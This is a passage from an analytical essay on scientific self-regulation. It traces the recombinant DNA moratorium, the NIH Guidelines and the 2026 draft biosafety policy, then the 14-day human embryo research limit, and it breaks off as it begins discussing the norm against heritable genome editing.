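Boyer described the early results at a conference in June 1973. Some of the scientists there feared that the technique could create dangerous organisms, and the conference chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee. The committee published an open letter in *Science*, *Nature* and PNAS in July 1974. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, list its four recommendations:

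- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria.
- They should think carefully before joining any other animal DNA to such carriers.
- NIH should set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
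- Scientists from around the world should meet to discuss how to proceed.

The moratorium seems to have held. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* treats it as the classic example of a true moratorium, in which scientists refrained from experiments while they worked out safe practices. It was fairly easy to keep. It covered two classes of experiment for seven months, until the Asilomar meeting replaced it, and the scientists able to break it belonged to a small network and knew each other's work. However, nobody inspected their laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

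Some Europeans doubted the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled that one person had accused the Americans of getting the first interesting results and then using a moratorium to keep others out. The Europeans would have had more reason for suspicion if they had known that Stanford applied to patent Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after the two signed the letter. Berg knew about the application but worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Cohen later said that Stanford would require companies licensing the patent to follow NIH's rules. This could have given the norm some force in industry, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

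About 150 scientists, nearly a third of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They discussed how, not whether, research should resume. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for work with a higher estimated risk, and to keep deferring certain experiments.

David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the direction of research, but decided against it. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected in an open letter that such decisions needed public participation. Excluding these subjects probably made agreement easier,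 since biologists could rank the hazards of particular experiments far more easily than they could settle who should benefit from genetic engineering. One participant later complained that the meeting had done little or nothing about the effect of big business on universities and society.

### How the 1976 Guidelines ranked experiments

NIH assigned a new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), made up mostly of biomedical researchers, to write detailed rules. The NIH Guidelines, which came out in the summer of 1976, combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, the least restrictive type of laboratory, to P4, the most restrictive (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to humans, so that an organism that escaped would probably do no harm.

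A scientist therefore had to consider where the DNA came from, what would carry it and what kind of laboratory the experiment needed. The Guidelines treated animal DNA as especially hazardous because scientists believed animal genomes contained dormant tumour viruses. Cloning rat genes required a P3 laboratory and a weakened combination of bacterium and plasmid that NIH had certified. Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments, including certain work with antibiotic-resistance genes.

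Each institution also needed a committee to oversee the work, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee. The rules applied to researchers with NIH funding, and a university that ignored them risked its grants. At a public hearing on the draft, some critics had warned that the rules would not cover privately funded research. NIH published the Guidelines largely as the scientific experts had recommended.

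### The race to clone insulin

The Guidelines soon faced a hard test as groups at UCSF and Harvard competed to clone the insulin gene. Bacteria that could make human insulin would provide a new source of a drug that diabetics needed. The groups worked with rat DNA first.

Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 with a plasmid called pBR322. The RAC had approved the plasmid in mid-January, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich mistakenly thought the RAC's approval was enough. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

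The scientists' later conduct is harder to excuse, though accounts differ on the dates. According to Yi, they learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and showed that one contained insulin sequences. Cook-Deegan says they learned of it on 1 March and that Ullrich destroyed the insulin clones on 19 March, after his department chair had spoken to NIH's deputy director. Even by Cook-Deegan's dates, the laboratory kept the clones for more than two weeks after learning of the breach. If Yi's date is right, it kept them for about six weeks and used them for part of that time.

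Ullrich then cloned the gene again with another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified on 18 April. The laboratory's directors announced the achievement at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach, which came out only after rumours led the university to investigate. Yi reports later suspicions that the team had not done the published experiment as described, because it had finished just three weeks after the certification.

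The breach probably endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan calls the plasmid that replaced pBR322 technically inferior and less safe, and NIH certified pBR322 itself that July. The scientists may well have thought they were breaking a paperwork rule. But a norm of waiting for someone else's judgment is of little use if people stop waiting whenever they are confident of their own. Boyer had signed the moratorium letter less than three years earlier, yet a researcher who observed his laboratory during this period said that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". That is one observer's impression of one laboratory.

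Boyer also wanted to make human insulin, but he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Genentech, the company he had founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from chemicals. This avoided the restrictions on natural animal and human DNA. The team made bacteria produce the human hormone somatostatin in 1977 and insulin in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

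This removed much of the danger that the rule was meant to prevent, though it looks like a loophole. A scientist who cuts up human DNA may pick up a dormant virus along with the insulin gene, whereas a gene assembled from chemicals contains only the sequence its makers chose. Riggs said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Here the Guidelines steered a company towards a safer method, though the company chose it mainly to save time.

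At Harvard, Walter Gilbert faced local rules as well as NIH's, because the city of Cambridge had prohibited P4 work in 1977. Fearing delay, he used his connections through Biogen, a company he had helped to found, to carry out important cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. Porton Down had the high-containment facilities that Cambridge did not allow, so Gilbert could avoid the city's ban and still work under containment.

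### Whether the evidence justified relaxing the rules

NIH began to relax the Guidelines in late 1978. By then biologists had discovered introns, stretches inside animal genes that a cell must remove before it can make the protein. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so an animal gene was less likely to work in them than people had feared. NIH scientists also spliced the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The cloned DNA was far less infectious than the virus.

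In the early 1980s, NIH quickly loosened the guidelines further by exempting some types of experiment, cutting duplicate reviews and passing more of the work to local institutions (Wolt and Wolf 2018, *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*). The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, judges that the committee had essentially finished its original task by about 1982. In the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, Walters says that in hindsight the research posed no unique dangers and that the rules delayed it by two or three years at most.

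Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 rules was that they lacked a clear process for revision, which could make a proposal to change them look like a violation. In Fredrickson's view, the Asilomar rules also restricted experiments so severely that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". For example, researchers had to put tumour virus DNA into bacteria to find out whether it was dangerous there.

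Scientists had reasons other than safety to welcome the new evidence. Companies were racing to make drugs, and European biologists did not want to fall behind the Americans. The European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of scientists, helped shape the American rules and later helped dismantle them. It had backed a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, which soon became obsolete as countries relaxed their rules. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish the RAC and turn the remaining Guidelines into a voluntary code. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee.

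Most of this relaxation was justified. The original fear was that ordinary cloning would create dangerous microbes, and experiments and experience gave scientists good grounds to think this was unlikely. But the evidence did not cover every risk. The discovery of introns was no reassurance about Genentech's artificial genes, because the company had designed them so that bacteria could use them. Mouse experiments with a few laboratory strains also could not show what would happen if a factory spilled thousands of litres of bacterial culture, or if somebody altered an already dangerous germ.

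### Companies and the Cambridge ordinance

The larger loss was in reach, because companies without federal grants did not have to follow the Guidelines and Congress never passed a law to make them. People at the time had thought some law was inevitable. Cook-Deegan reports that two bills were before Congress in March 1977 and that fourteen more followed over the next few years. The historian Susan Wright calls the outcome for private research a "non-decision".

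Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans for large-scale production to the RAC for review, and the committee had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. Approval could benefit the companies by reassuring the public. Fredrickson was later pleased that the RAC had helped prevent delays in moving from laboratory to factory.

According to Scheffler, commercial work soon made up 95 percent or more of recombinant DNA use in the Boston area. If the same share applied everywhere and no company had followed the Guidelines, full compliance by universities would have covered at most 5 percent of use. Companies did face other rules. From the mid-1980s the federal government relied on existing laws for drugs, food, pesticides and plant pests, which generally regulated the product rather than the technique used to make it. Some cities also regulated the laboratories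 themselves.

Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, was the best known. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, and its public notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci read about the dispute in a local newspaper and held hearings. He asked why scientists should do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a sociologist, to study the risk.

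The board reported in January 1977 that research could go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. The council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, required strict compliance with the Guidelines and created a city biohazards committee. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade research that NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their P3 laboratory was ready. The city's health commissioner answered such complaints from scientists by saying that if no organisms were safe enough, scientists had a reason to create them.

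In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one. Apparently nobody noticed until 1980, when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. By then the biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. The two-year lapse is a poor test of whether scientists keep to a rule after it ends, because they thought the rule was still in force, and Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH Guidelines to keep their grants.

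Biogen could have taken advantage of the mistake. It had set up laboratories in several countries, partly to avoid depending on any one government, and it told the city that it could go elsewhere. But its American scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers found neighbouring cities less predictable. One executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen therefore helped the city revive the ordinance, which had been written for research, and revise it to cover manufacturing.

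Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It objected to a full annual review of its permit because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could close at the next review. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981, with an annual inspection instead of the permit review. A year later, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president sampled water from nearby sewers and answered questions from city officials.

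Another company, the Genetics Institute, had trouble finding a site in cities that had no rules for this work. It first tried Somerville, next to Cambridge, where 200 residents came to a meeting and the city considered a ban. It then tried Boston, where neighbours of a hospital site organised against it and the city wrote a new ordinance. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Vellucci, who had come to welcome the jobs and taxes it might bring, told its chief executive privately that he would "roast" the company at the public hearing but wanted it in the city.

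By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, offered towns a model ordinance rather than fighting the rules, and later ranked the towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for biotechnology. Banks and landlords asked for proof that a company had gone through the city's approval process. A laboratory is expensive to build and hard to convert to another use, so lenders did not want a protest to stop a project halfway.

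This is the clearest example so far of newcomers accepting a norm they had not helped to make. They did so mainly because stable rules protected their investments, and the industry's model ordinance left decisions to a local health board rather than public hearings. This acceptance was local, however, and California companies tended to favour lenient towns. When Emeryville adopted its own rules, the biotechnology company Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them.

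### The dispute over self-regulation

In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues present the NIH Guidelines as the start of four decades of successful self-regulation. They credit this success to scientists who paused exciting experiments, cared about public health and were open to other disciplines, the media and the public. They say nobody has since matched that openness, so the episode may be a poor guide to how scientists normally behave.

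"Self-regulation" describes the moratorium well but is less accurate for what came after 1976, when NIH could withdraw grants, Congress was considering legislation and Cambridge had shown that a city could halt research. Walters himself thinks researchers were likely to follow the Guidelines because they knew a breach could jeopardise their funding. Scientists wrote most of the rules, but conscience was not their only reason for following them, and the insulin race suggests it would not always have been enough.

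Yi places J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society, among the critics who think Asilomar treated the issue too narrowly as a matter of technical risk and excluded people whom the technology might affect. This is a fair objection to how scientists chose the norm, but it does not show that the norm failed to achieve its purpose. The rule about keeping microbes inside a laboratory was narrow enough that a committee could check compliance, which may have helped it last.

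Wright identified three groups that dissented from the draft Guidelines. One thought scientists knew too little about the risks, another wanted the public better represented, and the third worried about research outside government funding. The third group correctly foresaw a gap in oversight that only Congress could have closed, because NIH had no power to bind every company. Scheffler adds that Wright and others too quickly assumed light regulation suited everyone in the field, since the companies in Cambridge wanted predictable rules.

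### Gene therapy and the end of national review

As fears about bacteria faded, the RAC took on gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients to treat disease. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried it in 1980 without authorisation on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH investigation found that he had broken both the recombinant DNA Guidelines and the rules on human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. The case shows that a funder could punish an American researcher for work done abroad if he still wanted its grants.

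The RAC wrote guidance for gene therapy trials in 1984 and 1985 and reviewed proposals case by case, though it declined to consider changes that a patient's descendants would inherit. Researchers carried out the first authorised gene transfer into a patient in 1990. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee, but the American Society for Microbiology and others objected. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

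NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials in 2019. The Food and Drug Administration still had to authorise them, and local biosafety committees still reviewed the ones the Guidelines covered. Patients kept their main safety check because the FDA had built up its own expertise in the 1990s. But the public could see less of the review process. Walters had pointed out that the RAC's reviews were public record, while the FDA considered applications in private.

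### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. The draft keeps the main features of the 1976 version. Compliance would remain a condition of funding, local committees would still review research, and laboratories would still follow four levels of containment. NIH (2026) describes the main changes.

| Matter | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
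|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Human pathogens, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins and prions |
| Genetically modified plants | Committee approval or notice for certain experiments | No coverage |
| Clinical trials that need committee approval | All that transfer recombinant or synthetic genetic material into people | Those with products that can shed, replicate or integrate, with riskier procedures, or with certain natural pathogens |
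| Review by part of a committee | Not allowed | Allowed for specified lower-risk work |
| Incident reports | Available under freedom-of-information law | Posted on the institution's website |

The most important change is that protection would depend much less on the technique used. The Guidelines grew out of a worry about recombinant DNA, so they could leave out a natural virus that was more dangerous than an engineered bacterium they covered. The NIH draft covers natural human pathogens. It also counts an organism as genetically modified if a scientist has changed it by older methods, such as radiation or repeated passage through cells or animals. If there were no recommended containment level for a new kind of organism, including those designed with the help of AI, NIH would have to decide on containment before work began.

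Detection would improve too. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they knew of them, and file a full report within 30 days. They could also report near misses confidentially to a national data centre. NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

The exclusion of plants is harder to assess. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records that some members of the American Society for Microbiology thought biosafety committees should not review non-biomedical plant research, while others wanted to keep the review so that work without a Department of Agriculture permit would still be examined. The draft defines biohazards by their risk to human health, which explains the exclusion but does not address the concern about work that needs no permit. The narrower review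 of clinical trials is easier to defend, because a product that can't spread, copy itself or enter a patient's genome presents less danger to other people.

The draft would still not bind companies that take no NIH money, though NIH asked for comments on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH had not published a final version by early December. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page says that the new policy will replace the Guidelines "when finalized", so the Guidelines remain in force. The new requirements would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final policy, in mid-2027 at the earliest.

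## The 14-day limit on human embryo research

The 14-day limit forbids scientists to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than two weeks after fertilisation. When governments adopted it, scientists could rarely keep one alive for even a week, whereas the rules for recombinant DNA restricted experiments that biologists could already do. For more than thirty years, researchers were unable to exceed the limit. Then, in 2016, two laboratories grew embryos almost to 14 days, and scientists began arguing for a longer limit the same year.

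### Why day 14

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. The next year the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare considered whether the government could support IVF research. It found such research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which it meant defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. One condition was that nobody should sustain an embryo past the stage when it would normally finish implanting in the womb, which the board put at 14 days. Another was that research involving transfer to the womb should use eggs and sperm only from lawfully married couples. American clinics now routinely treat unmarried people, so the board's authority can't explain why the 14-day condition lasted.

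Britain set up its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. Some people held that an embryo deserved full protection from fertilisation, while others wanted research to continue for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive. The committee looked for a cut-off that would permit some research, without trying to settle when life begins. It considered day 5, when implantation begins, and day 11, when, by its estimate, implantation ends.

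Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed day 14 because the primitive streak, a groove in the embryo, appears at about that time. The streak marks the start of gastrulation, when the embryo's cells form the three layers that later develop into organs. It also marks the last point at which one embryo can split into twins, so it is arguably when a single individual first exists. The committee also knew that the nervous system has not begun to develop by then, so the embryo could not suffer.

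These reasons pointed to a stage of development, but the committee chose a number of days because it wanted a law that courts could apply. Warnock explained in 2017 that if the law had named a stage, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have argued that it was developing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate every case. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote. She conceded that a slightly different number would have worked as well.

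The committee's 1984 report, the Warnock Report, recommended allowing research only under licence and only up to the fourteenth day (Hansard, July 1984). Three members opposed all embryo research and refused to endorse that recommendation. After six years of public argument, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the limit law. Research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Anyone who continues past that point can face up to ten years in prison. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each project and inspects its records.

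Other countries copied the 14-day limit. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) found a version of it in almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research. Canada, South Korea and Sweden put it into law, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis et al., 2021). Israel regulates the research without specifying a time limit, and Germany and Italy are among the countries that ban it entirely. The United States withholds federal money from human embryo research, but no federal law prohibits privately funded researchers from keeping an embryo past day 14. A numerical limit probably spread so widely because legislatures could adopt it without first deciding what an embryo is, and it also helped that scientists didn't have to give anything up.

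### A limit that cost researchers nothing

In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive and developing in a dish for more than five or six days, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a two-part briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body. Warnock gave the record before 2016 as nine days. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, write that 14 days seemed more than enough time for research when the American board proposed the limit.

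Matthews and colleagues point out that only one side gave anything up for the 14-day limit, although people often call it a compromise. Opponents of embryo research dropped their demand for a complete ban, while its supporters agreed not to do something that was impossible. Decades of perfect compliance therefore provide almost no evidence about whether scientists would hold back from an experiment they wanted to do.

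The limit was useful even while it went untested. Warnock believed that Parliament would never have permitted IVF and stem cell research if the ideas had come from scientists alone, and a fixed limit helped to reassure it. Her committee had not expected the limit to go untested for so long, according to *The Warnock report and the 14 day rule*, the Progress Educational Trust's account of a talk she gave in 2016. She recognised that opponents could now argue, "though of course not prove", that it had survived only because no researcher had the technique to break it.

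### The 2016 experiments

The technique came from work on mice. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group at Cambridge wanted to watch an embryo during implantation, when the womb normally hides it. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (Morris, 2017) recounts that by 2012 the group had found conditions that let mouse embryos develop through this stage in a dish. Serum from human umbilical cords in the culture fluid was crucial, as was a gel of the right stiffness, coated with proteins such as collagen, for the embryo to attach to. The group later adapted the method to human embryos and taught it to Ali Brivanlou's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York.

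Both groups found that human embryos could organise themselves without maternal tissue. The cells that would form the body flattened into a disc, and the amniotic cavity and yolk sac began to form. Both groups ended their experiments before day 14. Cavaliere says the oldest embryos were 12 to 13 days old, while other accounts say "up to" 14.

Cambridge's decision to stop is weak evidence of restraint, because continuing would have been a crime. The Rockefeller group faced no such federal law, and Matthews and colleagues report that it stopped out of respect for an international norm. However, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, set a two-week maximum at the time, and a laboratory that ignored them might have had trouble publishing its results. The Rockefeller group had also learned the method from colleagues who were bound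 by British law.

The scientists disagreed about extending the limit. Morris, who had worked on the mouse method in the Cambridge group, wrote that there was "now a strong argument for extending this limit", because researchers could then study gastrulation and what follows it. She accepted that the public debate would take some time. Zernicka-Goetz, who had more to gain from a longer limit than almost anyone, thought it should not change without more rigorous discussion. Two other prominent British biologists, Robin Lovell-Badge and Azim Surani, publicly called for an extension.

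For nearly a decade afterwards, nobody seems to have broken the limit. When the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the published research in 2025, it found no study that had kept a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where this might be legal. The international part of the review covered only a sample of papers, and a laboratory that had broken the limit might not have published. But growing an embryo to day 20 would have been a remarkable result to report, so the absence of such reports is stronger evidence of compliance than it would be for an ordinary rule.

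Researchers may also have stopped partly because growing embryos for longer was hard. The early cultures did not fully reproduce normal development. Other groups have since improved the method, and some have kept monkey embryos alive to about day 27, but nobody knows whether the same approach would work with human embryos. In Britain, at least, the limit now constrains research. The council's 2026 briefing, *Key Messages*, states that scientists destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, not because the technique fails.

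### From an outright ban to case-by-case review

Pressure to extend the limit built over several years. Participants in a 2017 Nuffield Council workshop saw potential benefits in longer culture but no particular reason to expect rapid progress. The Council's chair at the time, Jonathan Montgomery, thought Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. Warnock wanted to keep the rule for the time being, although scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days would teach them a surprising amount. She said her reasons had "nothing to do with science, and everything to do with politics".

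On 26 May 2021 the stem cell society became the first to act, dropping its recommended two-week limit on culturing embryos (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). Its new guidelines set no maximum and allowed a specialised committee to consider each proposal on its merits where local law permitted. The society also called for public discussion of the issue. The change gave up the clarity that Warnock had valued most, because an outsider can check an embryo's age far more easily than the quality of a committee's judgment.

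The society's guidelines do not override national law, so the change did not affect what British scientists could do. In countries without a legal limit, it removed the only explicit ban many researchers had faced.

In late 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the decision at a conference of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research. The trust's director welcomed it, according to *PET in the news*. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, reports that the Dutch Health Council had also recommended 28 days. Scientists can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations from about day 28, so extending the limit to 28 days would close most of the gap in what they can observe.

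The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further when it finished its own review on 8 December 2026, recommending a maximum of 30 days. This would give scientists more scope to study the early organs and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. Only Parliament can adopt the proposal, and the legal limit in Britain is still 14 days.

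The council consulted the public before making its recommendation, partly through a citizens' summit of 110 people. Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, objected that the summit never voted on whether to scrap the current limit, according to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026). That is a reasonable complaint about how much support the summit can show. The embryo researcher Norah Fogarty defended the summit's size as normal for such exercises and noted that the organisers had deliberately included minorities and people with experience of the treatments involved.

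### Models built from stem cells

While lawyers and ethicists debated the age limit for embryos, biologists learned to make structures that resemble embryos without fertilising an egg. They grow pluripotent stem cells, which can become any tissue of the body, in conditions that lead the cells to arrange themselves much as an embryo's cells do. Some of these embryo models look like parts of an embryo 18 to 21 days old, though they generally lack the region where the brain would form and the tissues needed for implantation. More complete models have reproduced development from just after implantation to the formation of the first organs.

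The 14-day limit fits these models badly. A model does not pass through every stage in order, and it can imitate gastrulation less than 14 days after a scientist starts growing it, without ever forming a primitive streak. Scientists therefore cannot use either the number of days or the streak to decide when to stop. Matthews and colleagues found it unclear whether many national laws on embryos apply to models at all, and Britain has no specific law on them. This gap is much like the one in the hypothetical laboratory, where the rule covered open flasks but not plastic chips.

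The comparison is imperfect because a pathogen is just as dangerous when it leaks from a chip, while an embryo model that cannot develop into a baby may not deserve an embryo's protection. People who value an embryo for what it could become have little reason to object to such a model. People worried about suffering should care only about whether the model could ever feel anything, not how it was made. As the models improve, it will become harder to justify forbidding an experiment on a 15-day embryo while permitting it on a near copy.

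The stem cell society has regulated embryo models more closely than most governments. Its 2021 guidelines separated "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues and could in principle imitate a whole embryo, from simpler ones. Integrated models needed specialised review, while scientists only had to report work on simpler ones to an oversight committee. The society abandoned this distinction in 2025 because the boundary had become hard to draw. Every three-dimensional model now needs a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. The guidelines also prohibit placing a model in a human or animal womb, or growing one outside the body until it might be viable.

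British bodies have proposed similar protections. The Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* describes a Nuffield Council plan to distinguish embryo models from embryos in law, ban their transfer to a womb and prevent anyone from developing a model that could feel pain. In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson agreed that any law on models need not copy the rules for embryos.

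Research has already shifted towards stem cells to some extent. British patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. Suggested reasons include scientists' turn to stem cells and the requirement that donors consent to a specific named project, which makes recruitment difficult. Yet the number of published studies on embryos rose over the same period. Stem-cell models are unlikely ever to replace embryos entirely, because scientists need real embryos to check whether a model is accurate. The 14-day limit probably applies to a smaller share of this research than it once did, but whether this counts as erosion depends on how much protection a model deserves, which nobody has settled.

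### Did the norm give way?

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the limit hardly restricted scientists when governments adopted it. Scientists began asking for an extension, she says, once they seemed able to go beyond it. She wonders whether it was ever a moral constraint or only a signal that some things were off limits. She also distrusts the consultation, because the public learned about the likely benefits from the scientists who would gain most from a change.

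The timing supports her. Calls for an extension came in the same year as the experiments, and the field's own society lifted its ban within five years, though no discovery in that time had shown that embryos matter less than people thought. The 30-day proposal also departs from the Warnock committee's reasoning. The committee had been reassured that the nervous system had not begun to form by day 14, whereas the new limit would let scientists watch it form. On any mainstream account, a 30-day embryo is still far too undeveloped to feel pain, so the extension would respect the concern about suffering. But it would abandon the argument from individuality, and the justification would be the hope of better IVF and fewer miscarriages.

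The other reading is that a norm works well if people who want to change it argue their case in public and obey it in the meantime. Scientists who wanted more time went to regulators, ethics bodies and the public, and no one is known to have grown a human embryo past day 14 while they waited. By contrast, in the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at UCSF used a plasmid before NIH had certified it, though they later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

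On balance, the evidence supports this second reading of what scientists did, but Smajdor's reading of how attached they were to the number. They gave up their commitment to day 14 quite readily once it constrained their research. The more modest norm that researchers should not change the limit on their own has held so far. That norm has some value, particularly in the United States, where federal law sets no maximum age and the society's guidelines have set none since 2021.

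It has not been a hard test, though. Few laboratories can do the work, and most of those in Britain depend on fertility clinics for embryos and on the HFEA for a licence. Little money is at stake, since drug companies generally do little research on human embryos. This could change if the limit were extended, which pharmaphorum suggests might let companies use embryos to test whether medicines cause harm in pregnancy.

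If Parliament does choose 30 days, the new limit, like the old one when it was set, will rule out only work that scientists cannot yet do. No one has reported growing a human embryo that long, and even the monkey embryos reached only about day 27.

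## The norm against heritable genome editing

The norm against heritable genome editing forbids starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose DNA someone has altered. One scientist has broken it, whereas nobody seems to have broken the 14-day limit. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, edited embryos that became twin girls. His work became public in November 2018, and a court later sent him to prison. Since 2025, companies that work openly and want the rules to change have also challenged the norm.

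### Body cells and embryos

Most of the body's cells, such as those in the blood or liver, are somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. A mistake in editing them may harm the patient, but the patient's children should not inherit it. An edit to a newly fertilised egg can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the cells that become eggs or sperm (the germline), so the child can pass the edit on.

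Doctors already edit somatic cells. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that US regulators approved the first CRISPR-based therapy, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Doctors in Philadelphia have since changed a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby with a rare metabolic disorder. But such treatments routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, and in 2022 a 27-year-old man died of an immune reaction to the virus used to deliver his treatment. Editing an embryo would take one injection in a dish. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that the procedure could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

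In the early 1980s, when doctors were starting to plan gene therapy, nobody had a safe way to make a chosen change in a human embryo. A few years later, NIH's advisory committee refused to consider heritable changes. The refusal restricted researchers as little as the 14-day limit did at first.

In 2012, Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that CRISPR, a defence system found in bacteria, could work as a general tool for editing DNA. It cuts both strands at a chosen point, and scientists then try to get the cell to repair the break by copying a template they supply. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* describes CRISPR as much cheaper, more efficient and more accurate than earlier methods.

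CRISPR still goes wrong in embryos. It can cut in the wrong place, or the cell can repair the cut incorrectly and occasionally lose a whole chromosome. It can also edit some cells and miss others, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can't rule out mosaicism before a pregnancy, because it can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If an embryo has 100 cells and the edit failed in 10 of them, a clinic that tests five cells at random has a 58 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

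### The 2015 summit

In April 2015 Junjiu Huang, a stem-cell researcher in Guangzhou, published the first report of using CRISPR on human embryos. He used embryos that could not have developed into babies. According to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), leading Western journals had rejected the paper for breaking ethics rules and containing little science, but an obscure journal in Beijing published it. Rumours of such work had already prompted scientists to issue three public statements calling for moratoria. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, pointed out in *Calling for “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* that these scientists disagreed on what to halt.

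That December the American, British and Chinese national academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee included Paul Berg, and its chairman was David Baltimore, who forty years earlier had kept the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda at Asilomar. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), approved of laboratory research on embryos but said that nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use "irresponsible" until two conditions held:

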